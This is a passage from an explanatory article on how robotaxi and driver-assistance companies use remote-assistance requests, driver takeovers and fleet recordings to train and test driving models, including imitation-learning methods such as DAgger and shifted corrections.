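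The arrangement worked for several hours. In a filing with California's utilities commission, Waymo (2026) reported that 829 of its cars spent some time in the affected area between noon and 11 p.m. At about 5 p.m., requests rose well above normal and replies slowed, leaving some cars waiting at dark intersections. Waymo suspended its service at about 5:55 p.m.

A remote-assistance system can clog quickly when a power cut gives hundreds of cars the same question at once. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 70 agents each take 30 seconds to answer a question, so together they answer 140 a minute. If 829 cars are on the road and each needs a new answer three minutes after receiving the last one, the agents can reach each car only about once every six minutes, and every car spends about half its time waiting. On an ordinary day the same agents would cope easily, because cars in different places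 run into trouble at different times.

During those 11 hours, Waymo's cars made 1,593 stops of at least two minutes in the affected area. More than 96% ended with the car driving on by itself, and people had to retrieve the others. Waymo also says its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. Dividing the number of stops by the number of signals crossed doesn't give a failure rate, because some stops had ordinary causes such as congestion.

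The backlog affected emergency services too. San Francisco agencies reported three events in which autonomous vehicles directly affected the fire department's response. In at least one case, emergency staff waited on hold for 53 minutes before reaching Waymo, according to KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures*.

Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune (2025) that this looked like an "operational management failure" and not a software failure in the cars. That seems right about the individual car, which was following a cautious rule. But the rule was a design decision, and it didn't account for what the other cars were doing. A commentary published by Stanford CIS, a law and technology centre, pointed out that some robotaxis were blocking others. Answering each car's request separately may not clear a jam like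 that, because the cars may have to move in a particular order.

Waymo has since added an internal alert for sudden rises in requests about dark traffic signals. Staff can also mark a whole region as having lost power, which reduces the need for cars there to request help. In March 2026, Waymo attorney Allison Drutchas said the company had learned to identify when a car should "trust its opinion and proceed" without a reply, according to Axios' *Robotaxi operators learn from stumbles*.

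The fleet learned from these requests mainly through the number of cars sending the same request at the same time, and Waymo responded by changing a rule. The agents' answers contributed little, since even a thousand replies of "yes, cross" would have taught the model little about an outage. As Waymo describes them, neither change depends on training the driving model on agents' replies.

### Fewer requests or safer crossings?

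Requests about dark traffic signals will almost certainly fall after this change, because Waymo has given the cars a way to proceed without asking. A drop in requests can't show that the cars cross more safely. Waymo's filing covers stoppages and doesn't compare the risk of crossings made with and without an agent's confirmation.

The most useful evidence would come from cases where agents told the car to wait. Suppose agents had checked all 7,000 crossings and told the car to wait at 70. Engineers could simulate those 70 cases with the car crossing anyway, much as Waymo did with its test drivers' disengagements in Arizona. If the simulated cars crossed safely every time, the check was mostly adding delay. Even a few collisions would mean that agents had been catching real mistakes and that Waymo needed another way to catch them.

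Waymo could also compare how often other drivers have to brake or swerve at dark signals, per thousand crossings, before and after the change. It would need to check for a new kind of error too. If glare hides a working red light from a car in a marked region, the extra context might make the car more likely to treat the light as dark. The car would then stop, take its turn and pull out in front of drivers with a green light, without sending a request.

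A fair comparison must include the harm from waiting. A car stopped at a junction can delay a fire engine, so the change might improve safety overall even if each crossing became very slightly riskier. Nobody outside Waymo can currently tell how large either effect is.

The fix is also narrow, because marking the region as a blackout would not have helped Waymo's cars handle the crowd in San Francisco on 4 July 2026. More than 100,000 people had gathered on the waterfront for fireworks. As they left, the cars blocked intersections, and some people were stuck behind them for over three hours, Entrepreneur reported.

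Police activity in Las Vegas blocked off an area with some robotaxis from Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, inside. Freeing them took about 10 minutes, even with help from remote assistants. John Maddox, who works on safety strategy at Zoox, called it "a huge learning opportunity," Axios reported, but he didn't explain what Zoox changed afterwards. Zoox records all of the remote assistants' inputs, so engineers could see which suggestions the cars couldn't follow and which one finally worked.

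Sometimes a stuck car needs someone at the scene to drive it. Axios' *Shooting chaos puts spotlight on Waymo's remote human operators* describes a Waymo car that blocked an ambulance after a mass shooting in Austin, when it stopped sideways across the road during a U-turn. A police officer contacted Waymo, got in and drove the car to a nearby garage. The episode took less than three minutes, and the ambulance found another route. The officer's drive gave Waymo something close to a takeover recording, although the officer's only aim was to get the car out of the way.

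### Do the answers train the model?

Miller (2026), in *Waymo's Remote Assistance Isn't Scandalous*, writes that each unusual case a car resolves becomes training data that makes later interventions unnecessary, but gives no evidence.

Waymo hasn't said whether it trains its driving software on remote-assistance records, or how it would check agents' answers first. The company told Markey that it logs all interactions between agents and cars and audits them regularly. It credited the fall in requests to continuous improvements in the driving system, without saying whether agents' answers contributed. Its December 2025 and August 2026 accounts of how its software learns from driving don't list remote assistance as a source either. Waymo may well train on these records, since it has the questions, the answers and the sensor data.

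Of the seven companies, Motional explains most clearly how it can learn from remote assistance. It told Markey in a letter that path plans reviewed by agents "can become high-confidence training data", which it can use to reduce the need for help and share what it learns across the fleet. That wording doesn't establish how many plans Motional uses or what effect they have.

Motional also reported that unusual stationary obstacles accounted for about 90% of its remote interactions in 2022 and about 6% by early 2026. It attributes the drop to better lane changes and other ways of avoiding obstacles. But these figures are shares of all interactions, not rates per mile. The share would also have fallen if interactions about obstacles had stayed as frequent while other kinds increased.

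Other companies explain how their staff learn from remote-assistance sessions more clearly than they explain how their models do. May Mobility, which runs driverless shuttles, turns badly handled sessions into simulations for its remote agents to practise on. It adds the agent's suggestions to the vehicle's log, but when the session ends it discards the raw data that was streamed to the agent. Aurora reviews recorded sessions to improve its product, which could mean retraining the model or just redesigning the agents' screens.

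A company that trained on agents' answers would have to account for how agents produce them. A Waymo agent sees the software's 3D picture of the scene beside the video and may repeat the software's mistakes. At Motional, an agent in a hurry may approve a mediocre plan because it is already on the screen. Training on that approval would reinforce the model's original choice. Engineers can reduce both problems by having a second person label the video without seeing the software's picture, its plan or the first answer. For the bus in Austin, a reviewer with the full recording could see that the stop arms were still out over the next few seconds.

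## How Tesla, Waymo and other companies describe their data engines

A data engine is a company's cycle of finding useful events in its fleet's driving, labeling them, retraining the model, testing it and releasing it. Most of what the public knows about these cycles comes from the companies' own talks, release notes, blog posts and submissions to regulators. Reuters (2026) provides an outside account of Tesla's, based on interviews with nine of its former data labelers and a former self-driving engineer.

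The companies say surprisingly little about takeovers when they describe their data engines. Tesla and Waymo both focus on automated searches through large amounts of driving, most of which involved no takeover.

### Bicycles on the backs of cars

In April 2019 Andrej Karpathy, then Tesla's head of AI, told investors how the company used customers' cars to fix a small fault. When a car ahead had a bicycle mounted on its back, Tesla's software detected both a car and a bicycle, so the planning software had to allow for the bicycle moving separately from the car. Tesla wanted the software to detect a single vehicle.

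To correct how the network handled bicycles mounted on cars, Tesla engineers took a few example images and requested similar ones from the fleet. The cars sent back more, people labelled each bicycle as part of the car, and Tesla retrained the network.

This kind of search can make a single takeover much more useful. If a driver brakes because the software has misread a bicycle mounted on a hatchback, the recording shows only that car, on one road and in one kind of light. A fleet search can add hundreds of similar scenes, mostly from the cars of drivers who noticed nothing wrong.

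Karpathy described a larger version in June 2021, when Tesla was dropping radar to rely on cameras alone. Engineers had written 221 triggers, which are rules for when a car should save a recording. One applied when the radar and camera readings didn't match. Another applied when the software classified the vehicle ahead as braking hard but the driver didn't brake.

Tesla tested the new network in shadow mode, in which a model runs in the vehicle without controlling it. The cars saved scenes where the network seemed to be wrong, and Tesla labelled those scenes, retrained the network and repeated the process. After seven rounds, the company had a million ten-second videos. Software on Tesla's servers did much of the labelling. It worked from recorded video, so if dust hid a vehicle for two seconds, the software could use the frames before and after to work out where the vehicle had been.

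At that time Tesla mainly labelled objects, and hand-written code decided how to drive around them. The single network in v12 replaced more than 300,000 lines of that code and was trained on millions of video clips, according to the release notes in Tessie's *Version 2024.15.15* (2024). A network like this can use the human driver's actions as labels.

### What starts a recording in a Tesla

*A Peek into Tesla's Autonomous Future* (Elluswamy, 2025) is the company's most detailed recent account. It is a talk that Ashok Elluswamy, Tesla's vice president of AI, gave to a workshop at the International Conference on Computer Vision (ICCV). He said that 30 seconds of input from the cameras and other sensors can amount to two billion tokens, the small units of data that a network processes. The network has to reduce these to about two tokens, the next steering and acceleration commands.

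With so much input, a network can easily learn from coincidences. If most of its examples of braking for pedestrians came from rainy streets, it might learn to brake for rain. Tesla tries to prevent this by choosing a varied set of recordings from what Elluswamy called "500 years of driving", which is more than the company could store.

He listed several ways to choose them. Engineers can write explicit triggers, as they did in 2021, or use small neural networks that look for a particular kind of scene. Tesla also constantly compares the model's predictions with what happened. For example, an owner driving with FSD off might steer around a mattress on the road. If the model predicted that the car would go straight, the difference is a reason to look at the recording.

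This comparison finds faults without a takeover, since a person is driving the whole time. But a mismatch between the driver and the model, like a takeover, doesn't always indicate a fault. For example, if the owner turned sharply because she noticed a bakery, a model that predicted she would go straight was wrong about what she would do, but going straight would also have been good driving.

The rare scenes that Elluswamy showed as examples of useful training data came from manual driving. He didn't mention takeovers when he listed the collection methods. However, a takeover would be an obvious trigger for collecting data, and Tesla's menu of reasons suggests that the company uses takeovers somewhere.

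Tesla's *Data Provision Disclosure*, which explains to owners what their products record, lists collisions, software failures and service requests as events that can trigger data collection. Owners have to opt in to "Fleet Learning", which collects video clips only in limited scenarios. Tesla also warns that its data may not capture an entire event, so the record of a takeover could be missing the seconds in which the fault began.

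### From imitation to rewards

In its European submission, Tesla says that FSD learns to "imitate high quality and safe driving from humans". As well as using customers' driving, Tesla had trained operators drive nearly 2 million miles by hand in Europe to collect what it calls "Golden Manual" data. This was about twice the distance its European test fleet covered with FSD switched on. Tesla therefore prepared for Europe both by collecting good driving to imitate and by looking for mistakes to correct.

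Reinforcement learning has also become more prominent in Tesla's release notes. The notes for v13, reproduced in Tessie's *Version 2024.39.15* (2024), list better "reward predictions for collision avoidance". The April 2026 notes for v14.3 begin with an upgrade to the reinforcement-learning stage, according to Tesla North's *Tesla FSD 14.3 Launches with 2026.2.9.6 Update*. According to the same notes, Tesla also searched the fleet for infrequent events to improve how the car handles objects that hang or lean into its path.

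According to those notes, the car now also keeps control during temporary system faults and recovers without the driver. Tesla says this reduces "unnecessary disengagements". This is another way the number of disengagements can fall without the car driving better in traffic.

The notes for Tesla's v14.3.7 in Tessie's *Version 2026.21.5* (2026), published in August, repeat April's sentence about the reinforcement-learning upgrade word for word, so an owner can't tell from them whether Tesla trained the policy differently in between.

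Elluswamy used the example of a puddle on a two-way road to explain why the company prefers learned behaviour to written rules. The car has to enter the oncoming lane to avoid the puddle. An engineer writing a rule for this would have to weigh how unpleasant a splash is against the danger of oncoming traffic, and the right answer depends on how far ahead the car can see. People make this judgement easily, and a network can learn it from them.

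Choosing rewards brings back part of that difficulty. Elluswamy suggested letting the policy drive in simulation and checking that it doesn't collide for a very long time. On its own, that test would give the highest score to a car that stayed parked. Tesla presumably rewards progress and comfort as well, but it hasn't published its scoring rule, so outsiders don't know whether a takeover counts against the policy.

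FSD v15 reached its first customers in November 2026. Its navigation now also trains on the routes that other Teslas take, initially near the start and end of a trip, according to Nedelea, in *Tesla FSD V15 Makes Your Drive Look Like Grand Theft Auto*. If dozens of drivers use the back entrance of a shopping centre, the model can learn to use it too, without anyone having to take over at the front. This could help with the navigation faults that were common in Ren and colleagues' takeover logs.

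Tesla took some of v15's training data from outside its fleet, using millions of internet videos to train the part of the network that interprets camera images, according to 凤凰网's *特斯拉FSD V15首批推送* (2026).

One correction in v15 does have a quick, visible effect. Nedelea writes that if the driver twice overrides the car when it slows for the same speed camera, the car stores that preference. Like the preferred parking position, this is closer to a saved setting than to fleet learning.

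### How Tesla tests a new version

Elluswamy called evaluation the most difficult part of the work. A model can predict recorded driving very well and still drive badly when it has control. Random recordings also make poor tests because most show uneventful motorway driving. Tesla therefore builds a balanced test set with the same tools it uses to select training data.

Tesla's simulator is a neural network. Given the recent past and an action, such as steering left, it generates the video that all eight cameras would record next. The driving policy, also a neural network, responds to that video with another action, and the loop continues. Tesla can train the simulator on almost any driving, including bad driving, because it only predicts what follows from an action.

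Engineers use it to test new versions of the network on past failures. Elluswamy showed a case in which the car had passed perhaps too close to a pedestrian. In the replay, a newer network began to move over as soon as the pedestrian emerged from behind a car. Engineers can also make a scene harder, for example by having a vehicle that had stayed in its lane cut across the Tesla's path.

A takeover recording could be used the same way for years, as a test for every new version. But the simulator also learned from data and can be wrong about how the pedestrian would have reacted. The talk included striking videos but no pass rates.

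Tesla does publish results for one set of road tests, in which a takeover counts as a failure. Between June and November 2025, trained safety drivers repeated fixed routes in Amsterdam, Barcelona, Copenhagen, Munich, Paris and Rome. According to Tesla, the software passed each junction, crossing or other test item if it got through safely and legally with no disengagement, and failed if the safety driver judged that one was necessary. Tesla says it hadn't trained FSD on these routes.

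The published results add up to about 233,000 tests and 2,267 failures, a pass rate of 99%. The car gave way in all 1,181 tram tests, but it passed only about 93% of the tests involving stop signs and bus lanes.

Tesla lists 611 runs, which total about 22,900 kilometres at the stated route lengths, so the car failed a test roughly every 10 kilometres. Tesla deliberately chose routes with many difficult places, and one takeover at a junction with traffic lights and a crossing might count as several failures. Even so, a car that needs help every 10 or even 30 kilometres is not ready to drive those routes alone.

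Tesla reports no safety-critical events in these tests. This is good evidence that the car is safe with a safety driver, but weaker evidence that it is safe without one.

Tesla also releases new versions in stages. An early build of v15, with about 40% of its planned improvements, was running in its robotaxis by July 2026, according to Internet Info Agency's *Tesla FSD v15 Early Build Now Running on Robotaxi Fleet* (2026). Selected customers received v15 about four months later, and Musk said a wider release would follow in December.

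Tesla says v15 is 25 times better in safety-critical situations, a figure based on how often drivers have to make critical interventions. Nedelea notes that the company gave no baseline and didn't describe the conditions. 凤凰网 adds that the claim doesn't mean 25 times fewer crashes. Nobody outside Tesla can check the figure without the number of miles driven, the mix of roads and the definition of "critical".

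### What Tesla's former labelers saw

Former Tesla employees described a less orderly process to Reuters. They remembered hundreds of workers in a Utah office watching clips from customers' cars, labeling good and bad driving, and passing problems on to engineers. Reuters didn't see the videos, Tesla didn't respond to its detailed questions, and each labeler saw only the clips managers assigned.

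Their accounts confirm that Tesla examines takeovers. Two former employees recalled clips in which drivers took over at the last second because FSD hadn't recognised pedestrians in a crosswalk. Clips of near misses like these normally went to a group in Palo Alto that had special permission to view them and that staff nicknamed the "trauma team".

Four former Tesla employees told Reuters that managers often started projects after a news report or social media post showed FSD making a mistake, although Elluswamy's talk makes the choice of training data sound mostly automatic. One project followed a video in which light reflected from a passenger's watch blinded a camera and shut FSD down. Another dealt with railway crossings, after reports that cars had failed to stop at them.

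Both accounts could be accurate, since triggers can collect recordings while people decide which faults to work on. In that case, a fault that an owner films and posts may get attention before a more common one that nobody films.

A company can have plenty of recordings of a fault and still leave it unfixed because it doesn't consider the fault important. Five of the former employees said that FSD clips regularly showed cars speeding, and that engineers and managers treated this as a low priority. One said that after Tesla introduced a more aggressive "Mad Max" mode, labelers regularly saw cars exceed the limit by 20 to 30 mph. A data engine that relied on takeovers would rarely flag this, because owners who chose that mode are unlikely to take over when the car speeds.

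The former staff also said Tesla prepared its software for particular places. Before the Cybercab robotaxi's launch at a film studio in October 2024, workers tested prototypes from 6 p.m. until dawn every night for weeks. Labelers spent hundreds of hours marking kerbs and lines on video of the route. In the six months before the Austin robotaxi service opened, the Utah staff doubled to about 300 and worked mainly on that launch.

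If so, the robotaxis' performance in Austin is weaker evidence of what the whole fleet has learned. A car may handle a junction well because of takeovers at similar junctions across the country, or because someone in Utah labelled that junction by hand.

Two large screens in the Utah office showed the miles between driver interventions. One former employee told Reuters that the figure "would go up and down like the stock market" and didn't consistently improve. The interviews took place before v15, so they don't contradict Tesla's claim about that version. But the fluctuation suggests that a single favourable comparison between two versions could be misleading.

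### Waymo's Driver, Simulator and Critic

Waymo describes a data engine that can run without takeovers. Its three main parts are the Driver, which plans what the car does; the Simulator, which creates traffic for the Driver to practise in; and the Critic, which evaluates the Driver's driving. All three come from the same large model, the Waymo Foundation Model.

They work together in two loops. In what Waymo calls the inner loop, the Driver learns by reinforcement learning in simulation, where other traffic reacts to its actions. The Simulator can also change the weather or time of day in a real scene, then generate matching camera images and laser readings.

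The outer loop starts on real roads. Suppose a driverless car brakes sharply for an empty plastic bag. In Waymo's account, the engine would handle it like this:

1. The Critic searches the driving logs and flags the hard braking as poor driving.
2. Waymo generates better alternatives, perhaps a version in which the car slows gently, and trains the Driver on them.
3. The new Driver goes through tests in the Simulator, where the Critic checks that the fault has gone.
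4. Waymo releases the new version only after its safety process has found no unreasonable risk.

In the process Waymo describes, no human ever shows the car what to do. In takeover training, the driver's correction provides at least a rough example of what the car should have done. Waymo has to work that out itself, and it doesn't explain how in its description.

People contribute in other ways. Riders and communities give feedback, and Waymo says in its August 2026 account that its engineers concentrate on the most complex cases. Automatic programs sort and label the relevant recordings. The Critic checks for unsafe or illegal driving, and for smaller problems such as uncomfortable braking.

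Waymo argues that without a good Critic, the Driver would risk "grading its own homework". The company's design doesn't entirely remove this risk, because the Driver and the Critic share a foundation model. If that model mistakes a certain kind of school bus stop arm for an ordinary road sign, the Driver may pass the bus and the Critic may not flag the error. The Critic works from logs, so it can also use what happened next, but Waymo needs people outside the loop, such as a parent who complains or an engineer who watches the video, to catch the errors the two systems still share.

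A second check runs in the car, where a separate validation layer tests each path the Driver proposes against physical limits and traffic law, and can block it. Waymo says expert judgement is also part of the release decision. Neither of its two accounts gives the score a new version has to reach.

### What a supervised mile leaves out

Most of Waymo's data now comes from driverless cars. Waymo says this mileage far exceeds its manually driven data, and that no amount of simulation, manual driving or testing with a safety driver can replace it. Waymo later added that humans or simulations might "unconsciously smooth over" new situations.

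If a car stops at a junction because a delivery van is blocking its lane, a safety driver might wait ten seconds, feel embarrassed and drive round the van. Engineers then have a recording of the takeover, but not of what the car would have done over the next two minutes or how the drivers behind would have reacted. A driverless car has to wait, ask for help or find a way out, and the log records what happens.

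The San Francisco power cut is a larger example. If the cars had carried safety drivers, the drivers would have taken them through the junctions where the traffic lights were out, and Waymo might never have discovered the backlog of requests.

But Waymo offers no experiment to support the stronger claim that nothing can replace driverless miles. A useful test would be to train one model on driverless miles and another on the same number of supervised miles, then compare them on the same scenes. Waymo also has a commercial interest in the answer. Tesla is trying to turn a driver-assistance system into full autonomy, an approach Waymo calls "a false summit".

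Waymo learned from its test drivers' disengagements in Arizona. A company can't responsibly send out a car without a safety driver to find out whether it will hit a cyclist. Safety drivers' takeovers are most valuable while the software still makes dangerous mistakes that a person can catch, for example in a new city or after a major change to the model.

Takeovers become less useful as those mistakes get rarer and the remaining faults involve hesitation, blocked roads or confusion between several cars. If a safety driver resolves such a situation, the engineers can't see how the software would have handled it. At that stage, a test drive with no takeovers may mean that the software is good, or that nothing difficult happened.

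In its European submission, Tesla counts 6.5 billion supervised miles on FSD, with owners at the wheel. Its robotaxis had covered just over 380,000 miles by late July 2026, according to Internet Info Agency, while Waymo reported more than 200 million driverless miles in August. If Waymo is even partly right, Tesla's larger supervised total doesn't make up for this gap.

### Motional, comma.ai and Cruise

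Motional told Senator Markey that it can train on the plans its remote agents have reviewed. If it does, that is closer to learning from a takeover than anything in Waymo's two loops, because a person judges a specific plan.

comma.ai sells a device that adds driver assistance to ordinary cars. Its software, openpilot, uploads driving data by default, including road video, though owners can turn this off. The code is public, so anyone can check what the device records. In 2025 the company's researchers described how they turn recordings of human driving into simulations and train the driving policy inside them, where it must respond to the results of its own steering.

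In 2020, Cruise, the robotaxi company that General Motors stopped funding in December 2024, described a system that labeled data without human labelers. The system predicted where other road users would go, then compared its predictions with what they did. If it predicted that a car would continue straight and the car made a U-turn, the error showed that the recording was useful, and the car's actual path became the correct label.

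This works well for predicting what other people will do. It can't fully solve the robotaxi's own driving, because the recording doesn't show what the robotaxi should have done. A takeover is valuable partly because a human starts to demonstrate that, even if late.

### The human signals that companies name

The table covers only what the companies themselves have described, with Cruise included as history.

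| Company | Human signal | Stated use |
|---|---|---|
| Tesla | Manual driving by owners and trained operators | Examples for the policy to learn from |
| Tesla | Routes that drivers choose | Training the navigation model |
| Tesla | Drivers' reasons for takeovers | Improving the software, by an unstated method |
| Tesla | Safety drivers' takeovers on fixed routes | Marking road tests as failed |
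| Waymo | Feedback from riders and communities | Finding driving that needs work |
| Motional | Plans that remote agents have reviewed | Possible training data |
| comma.ai | Owners' driving | Training the policy in simulation |
| Cruise | What other road users actually did | Correcting predictions about them |

None of these companies has disclosed what share of its training data comes from takeovers. They also don't say how many takeovers they discard as harmless, how heavily the rest count in training, or how many lead to a change in the released model.

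Ren and colleagues come closest to showing how much takeover data improves a model, because they report both the number of takeover segments they used and the improvement in simulation. A company could go further by training the same model with and without its takeover recordings and publishing both sets of test results. Tesla has the data to do this, but so far it has published release notes rather than such a comparison.

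## Training on what the human driver did next

The simplest way to learn from a takeover is to copy it. Engineers can add the recording of what the person did when the software was driving badly to the training data, and train the policy to imitate it like any other human driving. This helps, but a takeover mostly shows how to get out of trouble, and the fleet also needs to learn how to avoid it, which the driver didn't demonstrate.

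### How small errors grow

Imitation learning depends on a number, the imitation loss, which measures how far the policy's output is from what an expert did. The expert is whoever the policy copies, usually a human driver and sometimes a program. Zhong, Sicking and colleagues (2026), in *RoG-DAgger*, use a common version for a policy that outputs a path and the car's progress along it:

loss = |policy's path − expert's path| + |policy's progress − expert's progress|

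The bars mean that the program adds up the size of the difference at each point. If a path has ten points and the policy puts each one 20 cm to the left of where the expert drove, the first term is 2 metres. Training adjusts the parameters to make the loss as small as possible across all the recordings.

A small loss means that the policy agrees with the expert in situations the expert encountered. Once the policy is driving, its own errors affect what it encounters next. If the car drifts 20 cm towards the kerb, it is in a position that careful drivers rarely occupy, so the policy was trained on few examples of how to steer back. Its next output is likely to be a little worse, and the drift continues.

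Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, give an upper limit on how many mistakes a policy trained to imitate an expert makes when it drives by itself. If the policy makes a mistake with probability ε at each step in the expert's situations, it can average up to T²ε mistakes over T steps on its own. A policy that replans ten times a second takes 600 steps in a minute. With one mistake per 10,000 steps, it would average 0.06 mistakes a minute if errors never led to further errors. The upper limit is 36 mistakes a minute, because a single early mistake could cause the policy to keep making mistakes for the rest of the minute.

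Driving mistakes usually do less harm than that. If ε is instead the error rate in the situations the policy itself gets into, the extra penalty is at most uTε, where u is the largest penalty one wrong action can add if the expert does all the driving afterwards. For drifting in an empty lane, u is small because a driver can steer back within a second or so, but it is large for pulling out in front of a lorry.

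### DAgger and HG-DAgger

To get a low error rate in the policy's own situations, engineers need examples from those situations. Ross and colleagues proposed DAgger, short for dataset aggregation, which collects them in rounds:

1. The expert drives, and the policy trains on the recordings.
2. The policy drives and gets into situations that the expert would have avoided.
3. The expert supplies the action they would have taken in each of those situations.
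4. The program adds these answers to all the earlier data and trains a new policy on everything. The process then returns to the second step.

They prove that after enough rounds, at least one of the policies makes few errors in the situations its own actions lead to, if some policy can fit all the collected data well. One of their tests was a racing game in which a human supplied the steering.

The third step is awkward in a real car because the person is turning a wheel that isn't connected to anything. People steer badly when they can't feel how the car responds. DAgger can also switch control at random between the expert and the policy, but the driver may feel this as a delay in the steering and overcorrect.

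In *HG-DAgger* (short for human-gated DAgger), Kelly, Sidrane and colleagues (2018) instead let the human decide when to take control. The human watches the policy drive, takes over when the situation looks unsafe, and hands back control once it is safe again. The program adds to the training data only while the human is driving. This is close to what happens when a Tesla owner or a safety driver takes over.

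Kelly and colleagues tested HG-DAgger on a real car, which had to weave between simulated parked cars. Each trained policy drove five layouts of obstacles. The policy trained by plain imitation left the road six times and had one collision. The DAgger policy left the road once and had one collision, and the HG-DAgger policy did neither. Because the test was short, they treat the result only as a sign that the method deserves more testing.

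According to a footnote in the HG-DAgger paper, the method doesn't suit tasks in which the human can't quickly notice danger and react to it. An expert concentrating on a few parked cars can do so, but an owner on a motorway who hasn't had to intervene for a month may not.

### Learning to rescue the car too late

*Improving Policy Learning from Delayed Interventions* (Zhu, Meger and Dudek, 2026) gives the example of a robot that veers off its path. If the supervisor takes over just before it hits a tree, the robot learns to avoid trees, but it may not learn to stay on the path. The supervisor then has to keep intervening until a correction comes early enough to show how to prevent the original error.

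The problem can be worse in a driving model that plans several seconds ahead. The model that Ren and colleagues studied learns to output the path that the car took over the six seconds after each moment in a recording. If a driver takes over to swerve around a sanitation worker, the path that starts four seconds before the swerve contains four seconds of the software heading towards the worker and two seconds of the human's swerve. A model that copies this path learns to keep heading towards the worker for four seconds before swerving.

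Training only on what happened after the takeover would avoid this but would leave out the seconds when a gentle correction would have been enough.

People can easily take over too late. When people supervised a simulated agent for Zhu and colleagues, some didn't react in time. Others saw it making a slow mistake and waited to see whether it would recover. In some cases they took over too late to prevent a crash. The researchers also expect people to wait longer as the policy improves, because they will trust it more. If so, better software will give engineers fewer takeovers to learn from, and those takeovers will come later.

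It is also hard to tell which action caused a takeover. *Q-OIL* (2026) compares moments when people stepped in with moments when they didn't, and finds that the policy's latest action was about equally good in both. The difference was in the earlier steps, where progress on the task had stalled or gone backwards before people stepped in. A training method that treats the last action before each takeover as the mistake will therefore often pick the wrong action.

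Zhu and colleagues suggest asking supervisors afterwards roughly how late they took over. They assume that people take over once the recent errors add up to more than they will tolerate, and that inattentive people tolerate more. A stretch of driving that led to a takeover must then contain more error than one that didn't, as long as the person watching the second stretch was at least as attentive. From many such comparisons, a separate model learns to estimate how much error each action adds. The policy then learns to avoid actions with high estimated error, even where no human showed it an alternative.

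This reduced crashes in simulation. It would be harder to use in a fleet, because it needs information that companies don't normally collect. Tesla's menu lets drivers report why they took over, but not whether they should have done it sooner.

### Moving the correction earlier

Ren and colleagues had no such answers from drivers, so they used the minute of data around each takeover to construct earlier corrections. Their method has four parts.

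The first part moves the driver's own correction forward in time. Let p(s) be the car's recorded position s seconds from now, measured from where it is now. The shifted path is

q(s) = p(s + Δ) − p(Δ), for s = 0.1, 0.2, … 6.0 seconds

The program takes the path the car followed from Δ seconds in the future onward and shifts it to start at the car's present position. It makes five versions, with Δ equal to 0.5, 1.0, 1.5, 2.0 and 2.5 seconds. If the driver starts to swerve three seconds from now, the version with a two-second shift starts the swerve one second from now.

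A shifted path may not suit its new position. The driver may have braked by then, so the path could start at a lower speed than the car's. The program discards a shifted path if its starting speed differs from the car's by more than 5 metres per second or its direction differs by more than 30 degrees, and uses a random variation of the recorded path instead. Those limits are loose, since 5 metres per second is 18 km/h. A shifted path may also not fit the shape of the road. Some left the drivable area on the sharply curved ramp and in the right turn at night.

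The second part therefore adds alternatives based on the deployed model's own plans, which are useful when the driver's correction doesn't fit or the driver had no need to intervene. The program makes three random variants of each of the model's 32 paths by stretching or shrinking it lengthways and sideways. The 32 paths, their 96 variants, the recorded path and the five shifted ones make 134 candidates.

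In the third part, the researchers train a scorer, a separate network that rates every candidate in its scene. During normal driving and after a takeover, the scorer learns to prefer the candidate closest to the recorded path. For the six seconds before a takeover, it mainly learns to rate the recorded path below the other candidates as a group. Nobody knows which alternative was right, so the training doesn't specify one.

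This rule counts every takeover against the recorded path, including unnecessary ones. The scorer is also imprecise. On recordings of ordinary expert driving, the candidate it scored highest was on average 1.56 metres from the expert's path over six seconds, while the closest available candidate was 0.33 metres away.

The fourth part limits the harm that a poor judgement can do. If t is the present moment, t₀ is the moment of the takeover and S is a path's score, the program chooses the training target as follows:

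- target = best-scoring candidate, if 0 < t₀ − t ≤ 6 seconds and S(best) − S(recorded) > 0.1
- target = recorded path, otherwise

The program changes a target only in the pre-takeover window, and only when a candidate beats the recorded path by a clear margin. It replaced about 34% of the targets in that window. With neither restriction, it replaced about 78% of them, and the resulting model's pass rate on the test scenes was about two percentage points lower.

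The driving model then learns to imitate these targets. Training changes only the parts that propose and select paths, not the parts that interpret camera and laser scanner data. It can help if the old model detected a worker but braked late, but the new model still won't detect a worker the old one missed. The researchers plan to extend the training to the whole model.

### What the earlier corrections achieved

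The table compares the results of three models in Ren and colleagues' 587 test scenes: the model already on the road, the same model trained to copy the 11,162 takeover segments directly, and the model trained on the revised targets.

| Type of scene | Deployed model | Direct imitation | Revised targets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Another vehicle cuts in | 86.94% | 84.90% | 92.65% |
| Meeting oncoming traffic | 61.40% | 78.95% | 82.46% |
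| Bypassing an obstacle with oncoming traffic | 40.82% | 38.78% | 51.02% |
| Junction | 67.72% | 74.07% | 77.25% |
| Left turn across traffic without a green arrow | 42.55% | 63.83% | 72.34% |
| All scenes | 70.87% | 75.30% | 81.60% |

Direct imitation helped overall but did worse than the deployed model on cut-ins and bypasses. The percentages correspond to five fewer passes out of 245 cut-ins and one fewer out of 49 bypasses. The bypass difference means very little, and the cut-in difference could be chance. Still, a late response to a cut-in is especially dangerous, and the model trained on revised targets passed 19 more of those scenes than the one that copied the drivers directly.

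One test scene shows the difference timing can make. When a pedestrian stepped into the car's path, the deployed model braked at about 2.5 metres per second squared and hit the pedestrian. The new model braked earlier and harder, at about 3.8 metres per second squared, and slowed almost to a stop.

Other versions of the training help to show where the improvement came from. When the researchers used only the deployed model's 32 original plans as possible targets, the success rate was 73.42%. Keeping all five shifted corrections but leaving out the random variants gave 73.23%. With the variants included, the longest shift mattered a great deal:

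| Shifted corrections used | Success rate |
|---|---|
| 0.5 seconds | 75.25% |
| 0.5 to 1.5 seconds | 75.93% |
| 0.5 to 2.5 seconds | 81.48% |

(The number of usable scenes varied slightly between these comparisons, which is why the last figure isn't 81.60%.)

Neither ingredient helped much without the other. The large gain from the two longest shifts suggests that drivers often corrected the car a couple of seconds after the best moment. But the tables give only one result per setting, with no range from repeated training runs, so some of these differences could be due to chance. Increasing the number of random variants from three to five lowered the success rate by almost three points, for no obvious reason.

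The surrounding traffic only replayed its recorded movements, so a car cutting in couldn't take the extra space when the new model slowed down early. Success meant only passing the automated checks, which don't measure whether a passenger would have found the drive acceptable.

All the driving tests also used scenes from takeovers, where something usually was about to go wrong. A model that had only become quicker to brake or swerve might therefore do well in them. To rule this out, Ren and colleagues would need to test the new model in uneventful traffic and count how often it brakes or swerves unnecessarily.

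### Takeovers by a simulated expert

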